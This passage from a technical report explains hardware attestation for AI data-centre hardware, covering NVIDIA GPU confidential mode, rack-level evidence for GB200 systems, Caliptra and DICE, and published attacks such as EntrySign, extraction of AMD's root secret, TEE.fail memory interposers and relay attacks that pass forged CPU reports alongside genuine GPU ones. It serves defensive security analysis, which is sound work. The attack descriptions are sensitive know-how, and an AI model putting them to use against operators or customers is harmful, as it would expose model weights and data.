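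Relying on the GPU's report alone leaves a serious gap, because the report doesn't cover the driver, which negotiates the encryption keys. An altered driver could leak the keys even if the GPU ran genuine firmware and passed every check. The CPU's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, by measuring the virtual machine's software at startup.

Intel offers a service that combines CPU and GPU attestation. It checks the CPU's evidence itself, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed result, which can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel also accepts requests for GPU attestation alone but warns that this isn't a complete solution.

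A report also doesn't show where the GPU is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A customer who has paid for GPUs in a particular country can't use the report to confirm their location. Attestation doesn't keep the GPU available either, since whoever controls the host can switch it off. The report covers only the GPU, so the server's network cards and other parts need their own evidence.

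A genuine GPU can sometimes fail attestation. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than 550.127.05 didn't recognise the repair and could report a mismatch, even though the GPU was safe to use. NVIDIA tells affected customers to update the driver. After several such false alarms, staff may assume that the next mismatch is harmless too.

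### What an untrusted host could still see

Gu and colleagues tested how well confidential mode protected an H100 from the host. They used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors and assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential virtual machine.

The researchers first tried to read the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, through the 16-megabyte window that the host normally uses. They read the whole window in about 4.2 million four-byte steps, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. The number of non-zero values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that NVIDIA's firewall works. But NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,042 are harmless. The firewall also returns zero for blocked registers, so it is hard to distinguish them from addresses that have no register.

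They then traced six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What it carries | What the host could still see or affect |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Unencrypted details of the queue, such as its read and write positions |
| Transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of memory | Timing that gave away the larger transfers |
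| Fault reports | Memory errors in GPU programs | A counter that changes when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Data moving between CPU and GPU memory | Unprotected queue details in the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe freed memory | The orders themselves, and the signals that a wipe has finished |
| CUDA programs | Models, data and program code | Unknown |

The first route had the clearest weakness. NVIDIA encrypts the commands but not the information about their place in the queue. A hostile host that changes this information might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, even though the host can't read them. The researchers recommend encrypting the queue information too.

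The timing leak was cruder, letting the host learn something about the size of a transfer but nothing about its contents. Among 4,394 recorded transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

The unprotected signal on the erasure route could be more serious. SEC2 checks a signature on each order to wipe memory, so the host can't alter the order, but the signal SEC2 sends back has no such protection. A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still holds old data, though the researchers didn't demonstrate this.

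None of these experiments recovered a customer's data or a model's weights. However, the weights travel by the last route in the table, which the researchers could examine least because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of its CUDA software. They saw the software fetch and use encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts the data as NVIDIA describes, but they couldn't confirm that it encrypts everything it should.

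The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. Since the early tests, newer drivers have begun signing erasure orders with a dedicated key instead of reusing one from another channel. The H100 the researchers tested also had much older firmware than the minimum NVIDIA later set for confidential mode on the H100 and H200, so some of the results may not apply to current systems.

The tests covered one GPU at a time, but large models need several. When several Hopper GPUs run together in confidential mode, they encrypt their connections to the CPU but not the NVLink connections between them, because encryption would slow those links down. Someone with access to the links could read or alter the intermediate results of a computation. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

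### Arm Mali GPUs and FAARM

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and other small devices, also contain a small controller that schedules their work. The operating system's driver loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary file, and *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that no signature check or other step verifies it.

The researchers altered the firmware to write a test value to ordinary memory and then to memory that a TEE was supposed to protect, and both writes succeeded. They then built an attack in which the firmware waits until the TEE has decrypted a user's data for the GPU, then reads the data. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel, but a TEE is supposed to withstand that. The attack affects research designs that protect only the parts of the system their designers considered essential, which didn't include the controller.

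Adding the missing check isn't simple. These designs are attractive partly because they have only about 5,000 lines of trusted code, whereas Lu and colleagues estimate that the firmware-related code comes to about 60,000 lines. The firmware is also closed source, so outsiders can't audit it. Some device makers distribute it through GitHub, where a user could be tricked into downloading a fake.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes putting the check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor would verify the manufacturer's signature, reject any version no newer than the last one it accepted, load the firmware and lock that memory against changes. The lock prevents an attacker from swapping the firmware after it is checked but before it is used. Supermicro's second round of fixes had a related weakness, because the BMC could read one copy of a table and check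 another.

Hasan tested the idea only in simulation, on Google Colab, a cloud service for running code. The simulated monitor rejected every altered or outdated file, in 50 attempts of each kind, and took 1.56 milliseconds to check and lock the firmware. This shows that the procedure is logically sound, but it is weak evidence about a real Mali GPU, whose hardware may not be able to lock the memory properly. The timing also comes from a cloud computer rather than a phone. Using the procedure would require Arm or the device makers to start signing the firmware.

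A working version of FAARM would stop a device from loading bad firmware, but unlike NVIDIA's system, it wouldn't yet let a remote customer confirm which firmware was running. Hasan leaves remote attestation for future work.

### Relying on NVIDIA

Relying on NVIDIA's attestation services, which the company advertises with the words "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure", mostly means trusting NVIDIA. It makes the GPU, issues its identity, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked keys.

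Using another company's verifier reduces this dependence only a little. Intel can compare the measurements on its own systems instead of sending them to NVIDIA, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. In the ordinary arrangement, Intel can't issue a result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable.

The risk of concentrating trust in NVIDIA depends on which signing keys an attacker can use. A thief who stole only the key that NVIDIA uses to sign GPU firmware could make a GPU run malicious firmware, but attestation would expose it because the firmware's hash wouldn't match any published reference value. NVIDIA signs those values through a separate chain of certificates, so the thief would also need a key from that chain to forge a match. An insider with access to both keys, or a government that could compel NVIDIA to use both, could produce malicious firmware that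 passed every check.

Customers have to trust NVIDIA not to build GPUs that sign false reports, because no outside verifier can rule that out. But independent reference values would still help against a compromised release process or a dishonest employee, since the GPU could still sign accurate reports in both cases. To produce these values, outsiders would need to build the firmware from its source code and compare the hashes. They currently can't, because NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel driver but not of most GPU firmware. However, anyone can download NVIDIA's reference values, so customers could at least keep copies and notice if NVIDIA later changed the values for an old version.

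Even if NVIDIA is honest, a valid report doesn't mean the firmware has no flaws. NVIDIA's own releases for the B300 included power settings that allowed rare memory and data errors, and a report that such a GPU was running genuine NVIDIA firmware would still have been correct. An attacker who exploits a flaw in running firmware may also leave its measured hash unchanged, much as Google's network-boot attack left the firmware on the flash chip unchanged.

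Once NVIDIA learns of a flaw in a firmware version, it has to decide when to revoke that version. If it does so immediately, every GPU running that version fails attestation, and customers can't use those GPUs for confidential work until somebody updates them. If it waits until most operators have updated, verifiers continue to accept firmware with a known flaw. Customers who want to reject it sooner have to follow NVIDIA's security bulletins and raise the minimum version in their own verifiers.

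## Checking every component in a rack

A GPU's attestation report covers only that GPU. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs share one rack and work as a single machine. Eighteen compute trays hold the GPUs, CPUs and network cards, and nine switch trays carry traffic between the GPUs. An operator who wants evidence about the whole rack has to collect reports from many kinds of components and evaluate them together.

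### Who signs for what

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the parts of a switch tray that can produce signed evidence. A separate security chip, called an external root of trust, signs for most of them. A TPM signs the record of the tray's start-up. The GPUs and network cards in the compute trays have internal roots of trust.

| Part | What the report covers | What signs it | Protocol |
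|---|---|---|---|
| Switch tray's BMC | BMC firmware | External root of trust | SPDM |
| Switch tray's programmable logic | The file that configures the chip | External root of trust | SPDM |
| Switch tray's host firmware | UEFI code | External root of trust | SPDM |
| NVLink switch chips, two per tray | Switch firmware | An external root of trust for each | SPDM |
| Switch tray's start-up | Bootloaders and some UEFI settings | TPM | Signed TPM record |
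| GPU | Firmware and selected settings | Internal root of trust | SPDM |
| ConnectX-7 network card | Firmware | Internal root of trust | SPDM |
| BlueField-3 card | Firmware for its processors and network functions | Internal root of trust | SPDM |
| BlueField-3 card's BMC | BMC firmware | External root of trust | SPDM |
| Compute tray's BMC and host firmware | Outside the switch-tray document | – | – |
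| Power supplies | No entry | – | – |

The compute tray's BMC and host firmware probably have similar protection. The DGX B300's inventory lists external roots of trust for both, and NVIDIA's *Appendix B* requires a TPM in the compute tray of the GB300, the GB200's successor.

Power supplies are also missing from the newest version of the attestation documents, 6.0. In that version, NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the devices that support SPDM on the management bus, all of which are network cards, switch chips or external roots of trust. The documents cover networking products, so they don't show whether other parts, such as drives, produce reports. But an operator relying on them would have no signed evidence about a power supply's firmware.

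Each part with an external root of trust keeps two copies of its firmware in flash. The security chip measures both, so an attacker can't hide altered code in the spare copy. The chip also measures its own firmware.

### Trusted for being plugged in

The BMC exchanges messages with the other parts over an internal bus, using a protocol called MCTP. Traditionally, it accepted any part on the bus, because the server's maker had chosen the parts and closed the case, and anyone able to add another part could already tamper with the machine directly.

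That reasoning is weaker now that the parts have their own firmware. An attacker who takes over a network card remotely has access to the bus without opening the case. Moore also lists counterfeit parts and second-hand riser boards, which connect expansion cards to the motherboard, as ways to get onto the bus. According to his slides, the only credential the BMC checks there is being on the bus.

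In the same 2026 research, Moore reported that BMC software parsed these parts' replies unsafely. The BMC requests a description from each part, and the reply includes its own lengths and counts. If the BMC has set aside 100 bytes but trusts a reply's stated length of 300, it can overwrite 200 bytes of other data. Moore found the same kind of mistake in the BMC's firmware update code, which used untrusted lengths before checking the update's signature.

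Moore's slide on the bus names no affected product, and none of the slides describe an attack from a real card. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68124* describes a separate flaw in Linux's driver for MCTP over serial connections, which mishandled zero-length messages. An attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit it, and Red Hat considers the risk to its customers minimal because its standard kernels don't include the driver.

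With SPDM, a part has to prove its identity and sign its measurements. A counterfeit card without a valid key fails the identity check, and a genuine card with altered firmware should report a hash that doesn't match the expected one. But the BMC has to read a part's certificate before it can verify the part, so the code that reads certificates has to be safe.

Signing a report doesn't protect the ordinary messages that follow it. SPDM can set up an encrypted session for them, but NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM*, from version 4.0 of the documents, appears to offer that support only on request.

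### Collecting the reports

The verifier usually gets a switch tray's SPDM reports from the tray's BMC, which collects them and passes them on through Redfish. The TPM's record isn't available from the BMC, so the verifier has to get it from the tray's main CPU over a different network.

The BMC therefore delivers the report on its own firmware. The external root of trust signs the report with a key that the BMC doesn't have, so a compromised BMC can withhold the report but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

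A compromised BMC could still send an old report if the verifier doesn't supply a random number for the report to include. NVIDIA's switch software makes supplying one optional, and the BMC generates the number if the verifier doesn't. The BMC could then reuse last month's report and number, so verifiers should always supply their own.

### How reference values reach the operator

To judge a report, the verifier needs the manufacturer's reference values. NVIDIA distributes them for its networking products as a Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a signed file in a format that the IETF is still drafting. Each CoRIM contains one or more smaller records with the expected measurements for a component. IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026) recommends that the company that knows a component best supply the reference values for it, so the verifier may need manifests from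 every manufacturer with parts in the rack.

An operator can download manifests for ConnectX and BlueField-3 cards from NVIDIA's reference-value service, according to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*. The ConnectX manifests also come with the firmware. A switch tray has three manifests, one for each of its update packages.

The format is still awkward to use. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells operators to remove the first six bytes of a manifest before opening it with the standard open-source tool. A 2025 IETF wiki page describes a manifest for one version of ConnectX-7 firmware in which the record of expected values didn't identify the product it applied to, so a verifier had to infer the product from the name of the file's outer sections. The certificate for checking the manifest's signature was at a web address buried inside the file.

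These are nuisances rather than security holes, but they mean that somebody has to write and maintain special code for each vendor's manifests.

### From hundreds of reports to one verdict

A rack passes only if

- every part that should report has reported
- every signature, certificate and random number is valid
- every measurement that has a reference value matches it
- all the reports come from parts in this rack.

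A program that checks only the reports it receives will miss a part that never sends one. The operator therefore needs a separate list of what the rack should contain.

The last condition is the hardest to check. An attacker could answer the verifier's request with a genuine, fresh report from a healthy GPU in another rack while the customer's data goes to a compromised one. In a June 2026 conference talk on NVIDIA's approach for its newer Vera Rubin racks, two of the company's engineers listed such relay and substitution attacks among the open problems of rack-level attestation (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They also listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies, the rules that turn individual results into a decision.

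Existing services that combine results don't necessarily work for a rack. Intel's joint check of CPUs and GPUs, for example, relies on a security feature of Intel's CPUs, but the GB200 uses Arm-based CPUs.

The number of reports also makes false alarms a practical problem. A GB300 compute tray has four GPUs, four ConnectX-8 cards and a BlueField-3 card with two roots of trust, which makes ten reports. A switch tray has six. With 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, a rack produces at least

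18 × 10 + 9 × 6 = 234 reports.

If each component in the rack had an independent 0.1% chance of failing its check for a harmless reason, about one round of checks in five would include a false alarm.

### When one report fails during a training run

An operator's first step should be to request the report again with a new random number, and then to find out which check failed.

| What went wrong | Possible harmless cause | Sensible response |
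|---|---|---|
| No report | The part is restarting | Try again, then treat it as a failure |
| The two flash copies differ | An update is unfinished | Finish the update and check again |
| The programmable logic doesn't match | Somebody updated the BMC without it | Install both from the same package |
| A hash matches no manifest | The verifier has the wrong manifest | Get the right one, and isolate the tray if it still fails |
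| The signature is invalid | Few | Isolate the tray immediately |

NVIDIA's reference values are for parts whose two flash copies are identical, so a part with only one copy updated fails the check even if both copies are genuine. Staff should keep a record of this and other known causes of failure, such as the Hopper memory repairs described earlier.

Whether to stop the training job immediately depends partly on how often the operator checks. Suppose the operator collects reports once a day and the job saves a checkpoint every hour. When a hash fails to match, the firmware may already have been wrong for most of a day. Waiting for the next checkpoint adds at most an hour, while stopping immediately could lose up to an hour's work on every GPU.

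If a mismatch is unexplained, the operator can usually let the job reach its next checkpoint and then move the work to a spare tray. The operator should disconnect the suspect tray from the network but leave it powered, since a restart would erase evidence in memory. A checkpoint from before the last successful check is worth keeping in case altered firmware has corrupted the newer ones.

A customer using confidential computing should stop sending data to a GPU as soon as its report fails. A switch tray is harder to replace than a compute tray because it carries traffic for all 72 GPUs, so the operator may have to take the whole rack out of the job.

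### Caliptra and DICE

Much of NVIDIA's system follows open standards. The Open Compute Project (2020), through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, published requirements for attesting a server's components because there was no standard, open and automated way to do it. In 2023 it added a common way to use SPDM. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says the company's attestation follows SPDM and the project's guidelines. But an open message format doesn't let anyone inspect the root of trust that signs the messages.

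Caliptra is a design for a small internal root of trust that a company can build into a CPU, GPU or network chip. It starts early in the chip's boot process, measures the chip's firmware and signs evidence about it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, and both Caliptra's hardware design and its firmware are open source.

It gets its keys through a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), in which a device's identity depends on its firmware. The chip has a unique secret, and each stage of start-up combines the secret it has received with the hash of the next stage:

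secret 1 = F(chip's secret, H(stage 1))

secret 2 = F(secret 1, H(stage 2)).

F is a one-way function, so stage 2 can't compute the previous stage's secret from its own. Each stage gets a signing key derived from its secret, and the previous stage issues a certificate for that key. If an attacker alters stage 2, the altered stage gets a different secret and therefore a different key, and its certificate records the changed hash.

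DICE also helps after an attack. An attacker who exploits a flaw in stage 2 while it is running may steal secret 2 and sign reports that look genuine. But once the vendor fixes the flaw, stage 2 has a new hash and so a new secret, which the attacker can't calculate without secret 1. The verifier still has to reject reports from the old version, because the attacker can still sign those with the stolen secret.

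A chip can use DICE without using Caliptra. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) says the certificates in its external roots of trust comply with DICE, and the ConnectX-7 also has a DICE root of trust.

All four of Caliptra's founders design AI chips, but a company's support for the project doesn't show that a particular chip contains Caliptra. For example, the glossary for NVIDIA's networking attestation documents has entries for DICE and an NVIDIA security engine, but none for Caliptra. The documents therefore give no reason to think the GB200 rack's network cards or switch trays use it. A buyer who wants Caliptra should get confirmation for the exact chip and version.

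### Outside audits of firmware

Attestation can't detect flaws in approved firmware, so the Open Compute Project also runs S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme in which approved security companies review firmware for its makers. The reviewers can examine unpublished source code. They then issue a short report that identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash.

An operator can compare that hash with the one in a device's attestation report to confirm that the device runs the version the reviewers examined. An audit like this might have caught Supermicro's faulty signature check.

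A review covers only one version of the firmware, because any change to the firmware changes its hash. If version 7 has passed a review and version 8 fixes an urgent flaw, an operator who insists on reviewed firmware has to stay on version 7 until the reviewers finish checking version 8. It would be safer to install the fix and have the reviewers check the changes afterwards. As with Caliptra, a maker's participation doesn't mean that all its AI chips have been through the process.

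### Open design and dependence on one vendor

With an open root of trust, outsiders can look for mistakes without the manufacturer's permission, and smaller chip companies don't have to design their own. But openness doesn't guarantee that anybody will look, as the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II showed. A mistake in a shared design would also affect chips from several companies, and an update may not be able to fix a flaw in the hardware.

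With Caliptra, buyers still have to trust the manufacturer, which makes the chip and normally certifies its identity. Its main advantage over a closed design is that buyers can check more of the manufacturer's claims.

NVIDIA could reduce customers' dependence on it without changing its chips' internal design. SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains, and NVIDIA's is in the first slot. An owner could use another slot to mark each part as belonging to a particular rack, which would make it harder to substitute a report from elsewhere. But NVIDIA's external roots of trust don't support anyone else's certificates. NVIDIA lets customers write their own verifiers, so they can at least set their own rules.

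### Whether anybody checks

It isn't clear how many operators verify these reports. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* (2026) says this check in its rack-management software is meant to "try and prove" that a machine started in a known, secure state, but the check is off by default. Some of the GPU clouds in the SemiAnalysis tests had no automated system even for installing firmware, so they probably weren't comparing hundreds of hashes per rack.

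Regular verification is probably uncommon outside the largest operators and customers who use confidential computing. A customer can get some idea of whether a provider does it by asking which report failed most recently and what the staff did about it. A provider that checks thousands of parts every day should have an example, since mismatches can have ordinary causes.

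## Attacks that forge attestation reports

A customer who accepts an attestation report assumes that only the genuine chip has the signing key, and that the code the report describes works as its maker intended. In 2025, researchers broke one of these assumptions on AMD's server processors and the other on Intel's. Both results matter for AI because confidential computing on a GPU also depends on the CPU. AMD protects confidential virtual machines with SEV-SNP, and Intel with TDX.

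### EntrySign and the wrong kind of hash

Microcode is code inside a CPU that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD fixes faults by issuing microcode patches, and the processor is supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed. The processor hashes the public key that comes with a patch to confirm the key is AMD's. It then hashes the patch and checks the signature against that hash.

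A hash function used this way has to resist collisions, meaning nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same hash. Otherwise, a signature on a harmless patch is also valid for a malicious one with the same hash.

AMD used CMAC, a function with a different purpose. It lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that nobody has changed a message between them, and it protects only against people who don't have the key. A toy version shows why. It starts at 0, adds the first digit of the message, keeps the last digit of the sum and replaces it using a secret table. It then adds the next digit to the result and repeats the process until the message ends.

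| Last digit of sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

For the message 352, the running value goes from 0 to 0, then 2, then 6, so the code is 6. An attacker wants a message that starts with 91 to have the same code. According to the table, the running value after 91 is 6. Only a sum ending in 4 gives a final code of 6, so the attacker appends the digit 8 to make 6 + 8 = 14, and 918 has the same code as 352. Without the table, the attacker wouldn't know which digit to append. Real CMAC works on blocks of 128 bits, which have far too many possible values to guess, but someone with the key can correct the result in much the same way.

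AMD used the published NIST example key mentioned earlier from the first generation of its Zen processors until at least the fourth. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that even a secret key would have been a poor choice, because every processor needs the same key to check patches, and anyone who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others. Google's researchers, who named the flaw EntrySign, forged public keys with the same hash as AMD's and made a patch with the same signature as a genuine one.

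### A genuine report from an altered processor

AMD lists all its EPYC server processors from the 7001 series to the 9005 series (Zen 1 to Zen 5) as affected. An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which would normally limit the danger, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from host administrators. Malicious microcode could expose or change the data in a customer's virtual machine.

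EntrySign didn't reveal the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. A separate security processor holds that key and could keep signing reports while the main processor ran unauthorised microcode, so the customer would receive a validly signed but misleading report.

The repair replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. Because the faulty check is in the chip's read-only memory, the server must reload the repair at every start, before an attacker can load a bad patch. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) therefore warns that operating-system updates alone can't fully fix the flaw. Owners need new boot firmware from the server's manufacturer.

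| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| Mid-December 2024 | AMD sends fixes for the 7001 to 9004 series to manufacturers |
| 21 January 2025 | A Google researcher finds the fix listed on an ASUS download page |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google announce the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and its tools |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds Zen 5 to its bulletin |

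AMD had planned to release server firmware for its Zen 5 chips in April 2025, so owners of those chips may have had no fix when Google released its tools. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists the firmware version that contains the fix for each board. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), from another server maker, MiTAC Computing, is dated 3 June, the day AMD revised its own bulletin. MiTAC may therefore have been updating an older notice rather than announcing the flaw three months late. According to MiTAC, AMD had received no reports of attacks.

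Unauthorised microcode disappears when the machine restarts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*, but this does little to protect a customer whose provider can load it again. The customer can check the version numbers in the attestation report and refuse any machine without the fix, provided that old firmware can't report a newer version number.

### Keys tied to the firmware version

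In AMD's earlier confidential computing systems, one unchanging key signed every report. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to steal the key, and then forge reports for any version. SEV-SNP gives each firmware version a different key. The chip contains a root secret, and at start-up it hashes that secret repeatedly before passing the result to the firmware. Leaving out some details, version *v* receives

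seed(*v*) = the root secret after 255 − *v* rounds of hashing.

Version 7's seed is the result of 248 rounds of hashing, and version 8's is the result of 247. Version 8 can calculate version 7's seed with one more round, but version 7 can't reverse the hash to get version 8's. If an attacker steals version 7's key, customers can recover by requiring version 8.

This works only while the root secret stays hidden. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it from an EPYC 7413, a chip from Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A flaw in the chip's read-only start-up code, which AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving details, let them run their own code on the security processor. AMD had blocked such code from reading the fuses that store the root secret but hadn't properly blocked it from changing them, and the researchers used that gap to work out the secret.

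With the root secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, so requiring a newer version no longer helps. The attack also needs no physical access. Shen and Qin rewrote the server's boot flash through its BMC, which an intruder could do after one of the BMC attacks described earlier.

When the researchers reported the second step in April 2026, AMD replied that it didn't need to act because the attack depended on the flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing because versioned keys exist to limit the damage after somebody breaks an old version. For SEV-SNP users, AMD's remedy for the 2021 flaw was to let attestation expose any machine still running the old firmware, and the new attack defeats that remedy.

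The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it isn't evidence that newer EPYC chips have the same weakness. But Milan's start-up code can't be changed, and even owners who don't use SEV-SNP could receive a server with malicious firmware that boots normally. AMD advises them to rewrite the boot flash with an official image.

### Reading a key from the memory bus

TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, attacks the connection between a CPU and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer, a device that sits on this connection and lets an attacker record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

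The traffic is encrypted, but on the tested machines, the same data written to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise when it repeats.

Suppose that a program signs a report using a secret number, 737, one digit at a time. It first prepares a table with an entry for each possible digit, then fetches the entries it needs. The attacker records what each entry looks like when encrypted:

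| Digit | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|
| 3 | Q8 |
| 7 | M2 |

If the program then fetches M2, Q8 and M2, the attacker learns that the secret number is 737 without decrypting anything. Chuang and colleagues used this approach on Intel's signing software and could calculate a signing key from a single signature.

The attack requires control of the host's software as well as physical access to its memory. A server with TDX needs at least eight memory modules, and the interposer could watch only one channel of one module, so the researchers changed the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also controlled the timing of the protected program. An outsider with a few minutes in a server room would struggle to do all this, but the server's operator, who controls both the hardware and the host, could do it much more easily. According to *Physical integrity,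 attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

On fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, the researchers obtained the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. This let them sign any TDX report, as well as reports for SGX, Intel's older system for protecting a single program. The forum post describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. That exposes the program's secrets but not AMD's attestation key.

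Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on third-generation Xeons with older DDR4 memory. An even earlier attack, BadRAM, made a memory module report twice its real size. Shen and Qin note that some similar memory attacks need only software.

Intel's older SGX processors for PCs used stronger memory encryption that hid repeated data, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that encryption to protect as much as a terabyte. NVIDIA made the opposite choice for the connection between the CPU and the GPU, where the changing encryption input described earlier prevents identical encrypted messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call such messages "unacceptable" because they might help an attacker.

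### A genuine GPU behind a forged CPU report

Chuang and colleagues didn't steal a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in another computer, while running a language-model interface with no TEE protection at all. In outline, such a deception could work as follows:

1. The customer sends a random number and asks for evidence about a confidential virtual machine and its GPU.
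2. The attacker starts an ordinary virtual machine and uses the stolen Intel key to sign a report that describes a protected one.
3. The attacker forwards the random number to a genuine GPU elsewhere, which returns an accurate report about itself.
4. Both reports pass, and the customer sends a model and data to the ordinary virtual machine.

The GPU's report is fresh and correctly signed, so NVIDIA has no stolen key to revoke. Step 3 is a relay attack like those NVIDIA's engineers listed as an open problem for racks.

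Attaching a genuine GPU to that machine wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker can read the virtual machine's memory, including the keys the driver shares with the GPU.

### The chipmakers' replies

Intel replied that TEE.fail doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that such attacks are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigations.

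NVIDIA's 2025 white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope but includes "basic" ones. One of its stated goals is to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code, and the equipment used in TEE.fail closely fits that description. NVIDIA can encrypt what enters and leaves its GPUs, but the paper leaves protection of the host's memory to the CPU makers, who make no such promise about interposers. In an older post, NVIDIA went further and said a TEE blocks access by "anyone with physical access to the servers".

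The argument for excluding physical attacks is that data centres have guards, locked cages and cameras, which cost less than making every memory chip resist a determined engineer. Confidential computing still protects a customer against a remote intruder, another tenant on the same host or an administrator who never enters the building. That could be enough for a customer who trusts the cloud company but not every employee or piece of software.

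Physical security isn't enough for a customer who doesn't trust the operator, because the operator of a GPU cloud hires the guards and owns the cameras. A developer who puts valuable model weights on rented servers may fear that the operator will copy them, or that a government will order it to. Confidential computing appeals to such a developer because it seems to remove the need to trust the operator. TEE.fail brings that need back, and the researchers say users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

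The exclusion also leaves a gap in well-guarded buildings, because a stolen Intel key can sign reports for machines other than the one it came from. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge reports for an ordinary machine in a data centre. The guards wouldn't notice anything, because nobody would have opened a server there.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail by attackers. But an interposer that only reads memory traffic can operate without leaving a trace on the machine, and an operator who used one in an attack would have good reason to hide it.

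### Recovering after a key leaks

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft. The Intel machine in the TEE.fail tests was fully updated and in good standing when the attack extracted its key, so a verifier had no warning. Issuing the machine a new key doesn't help much, because an operator with the same interposer can extract that one too. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update.

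Revoking a single Milan chip's certificates would address a known theft but not later ones. A cautious customer could refuse to use any Milan processor for confidential work.

Revocation also can't undo an earlier leak. A customer can replace a password or an encryption key that went to a fraudulent machine, but can't take back model weights that an attacker has copied. Giving each machine only the secrets it needs limits the damage. The blockchain network Secret stored one master key in the protected memory of every participating computer, and Chuang and colleagues recovered it by attacking a single node.

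Location checks are meant to ensure that the CPU is in a building where outsiders can't tamper with it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. A stricter approach is to list individual CPUs in approved buildings and send secrets only to those. This would stop an attacker who buys a server to use at home, because its CPU wouldn't be on the list. Several blockchain projects were adopting location checks or CPU lists after TEE.fail. Both depend on trusting whoever vouches for the building, so they can't protect a customer from the building's owner unless somebody independent controls access.

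The same problem affects tamper detection. Fitting an interposer normally means shutting down the server and opening its case, which a seal or sensor could reveal. But a sensor that reports through the operator's BMC is poor evidence against the operator, who may also have fitted the interposer before the rental began. An outside inspector could seal the servers, but the customer would learn of a broken seal only at the next inspection, perhaps long after the key was stolen. Chuang and colleagues regard memory encryption that hides repeated values as the more basic remedy, but say that doing this for large memories needs more research.

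### AMD's fixes in 2026

AMD continued to fix the flaws it considers in scope. Its bulletin of 10 February 2026 covers 19 vulnerabilities, three of them high-severity, that AMD and outside auditors found in SEV-SNP, the IOMMU and other parts of its EPYC platforms. As with EntrySign, owners must wait for their server maker to issue boot firmware. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists the fixed firmware versions for boards from four generations. One is the H14DSG-OD, the board in the eight-GPU AMD server described earlier, which needed version 1.3 for EntrySign and now needs version 1.8. Its BMC firmware is a separate update.

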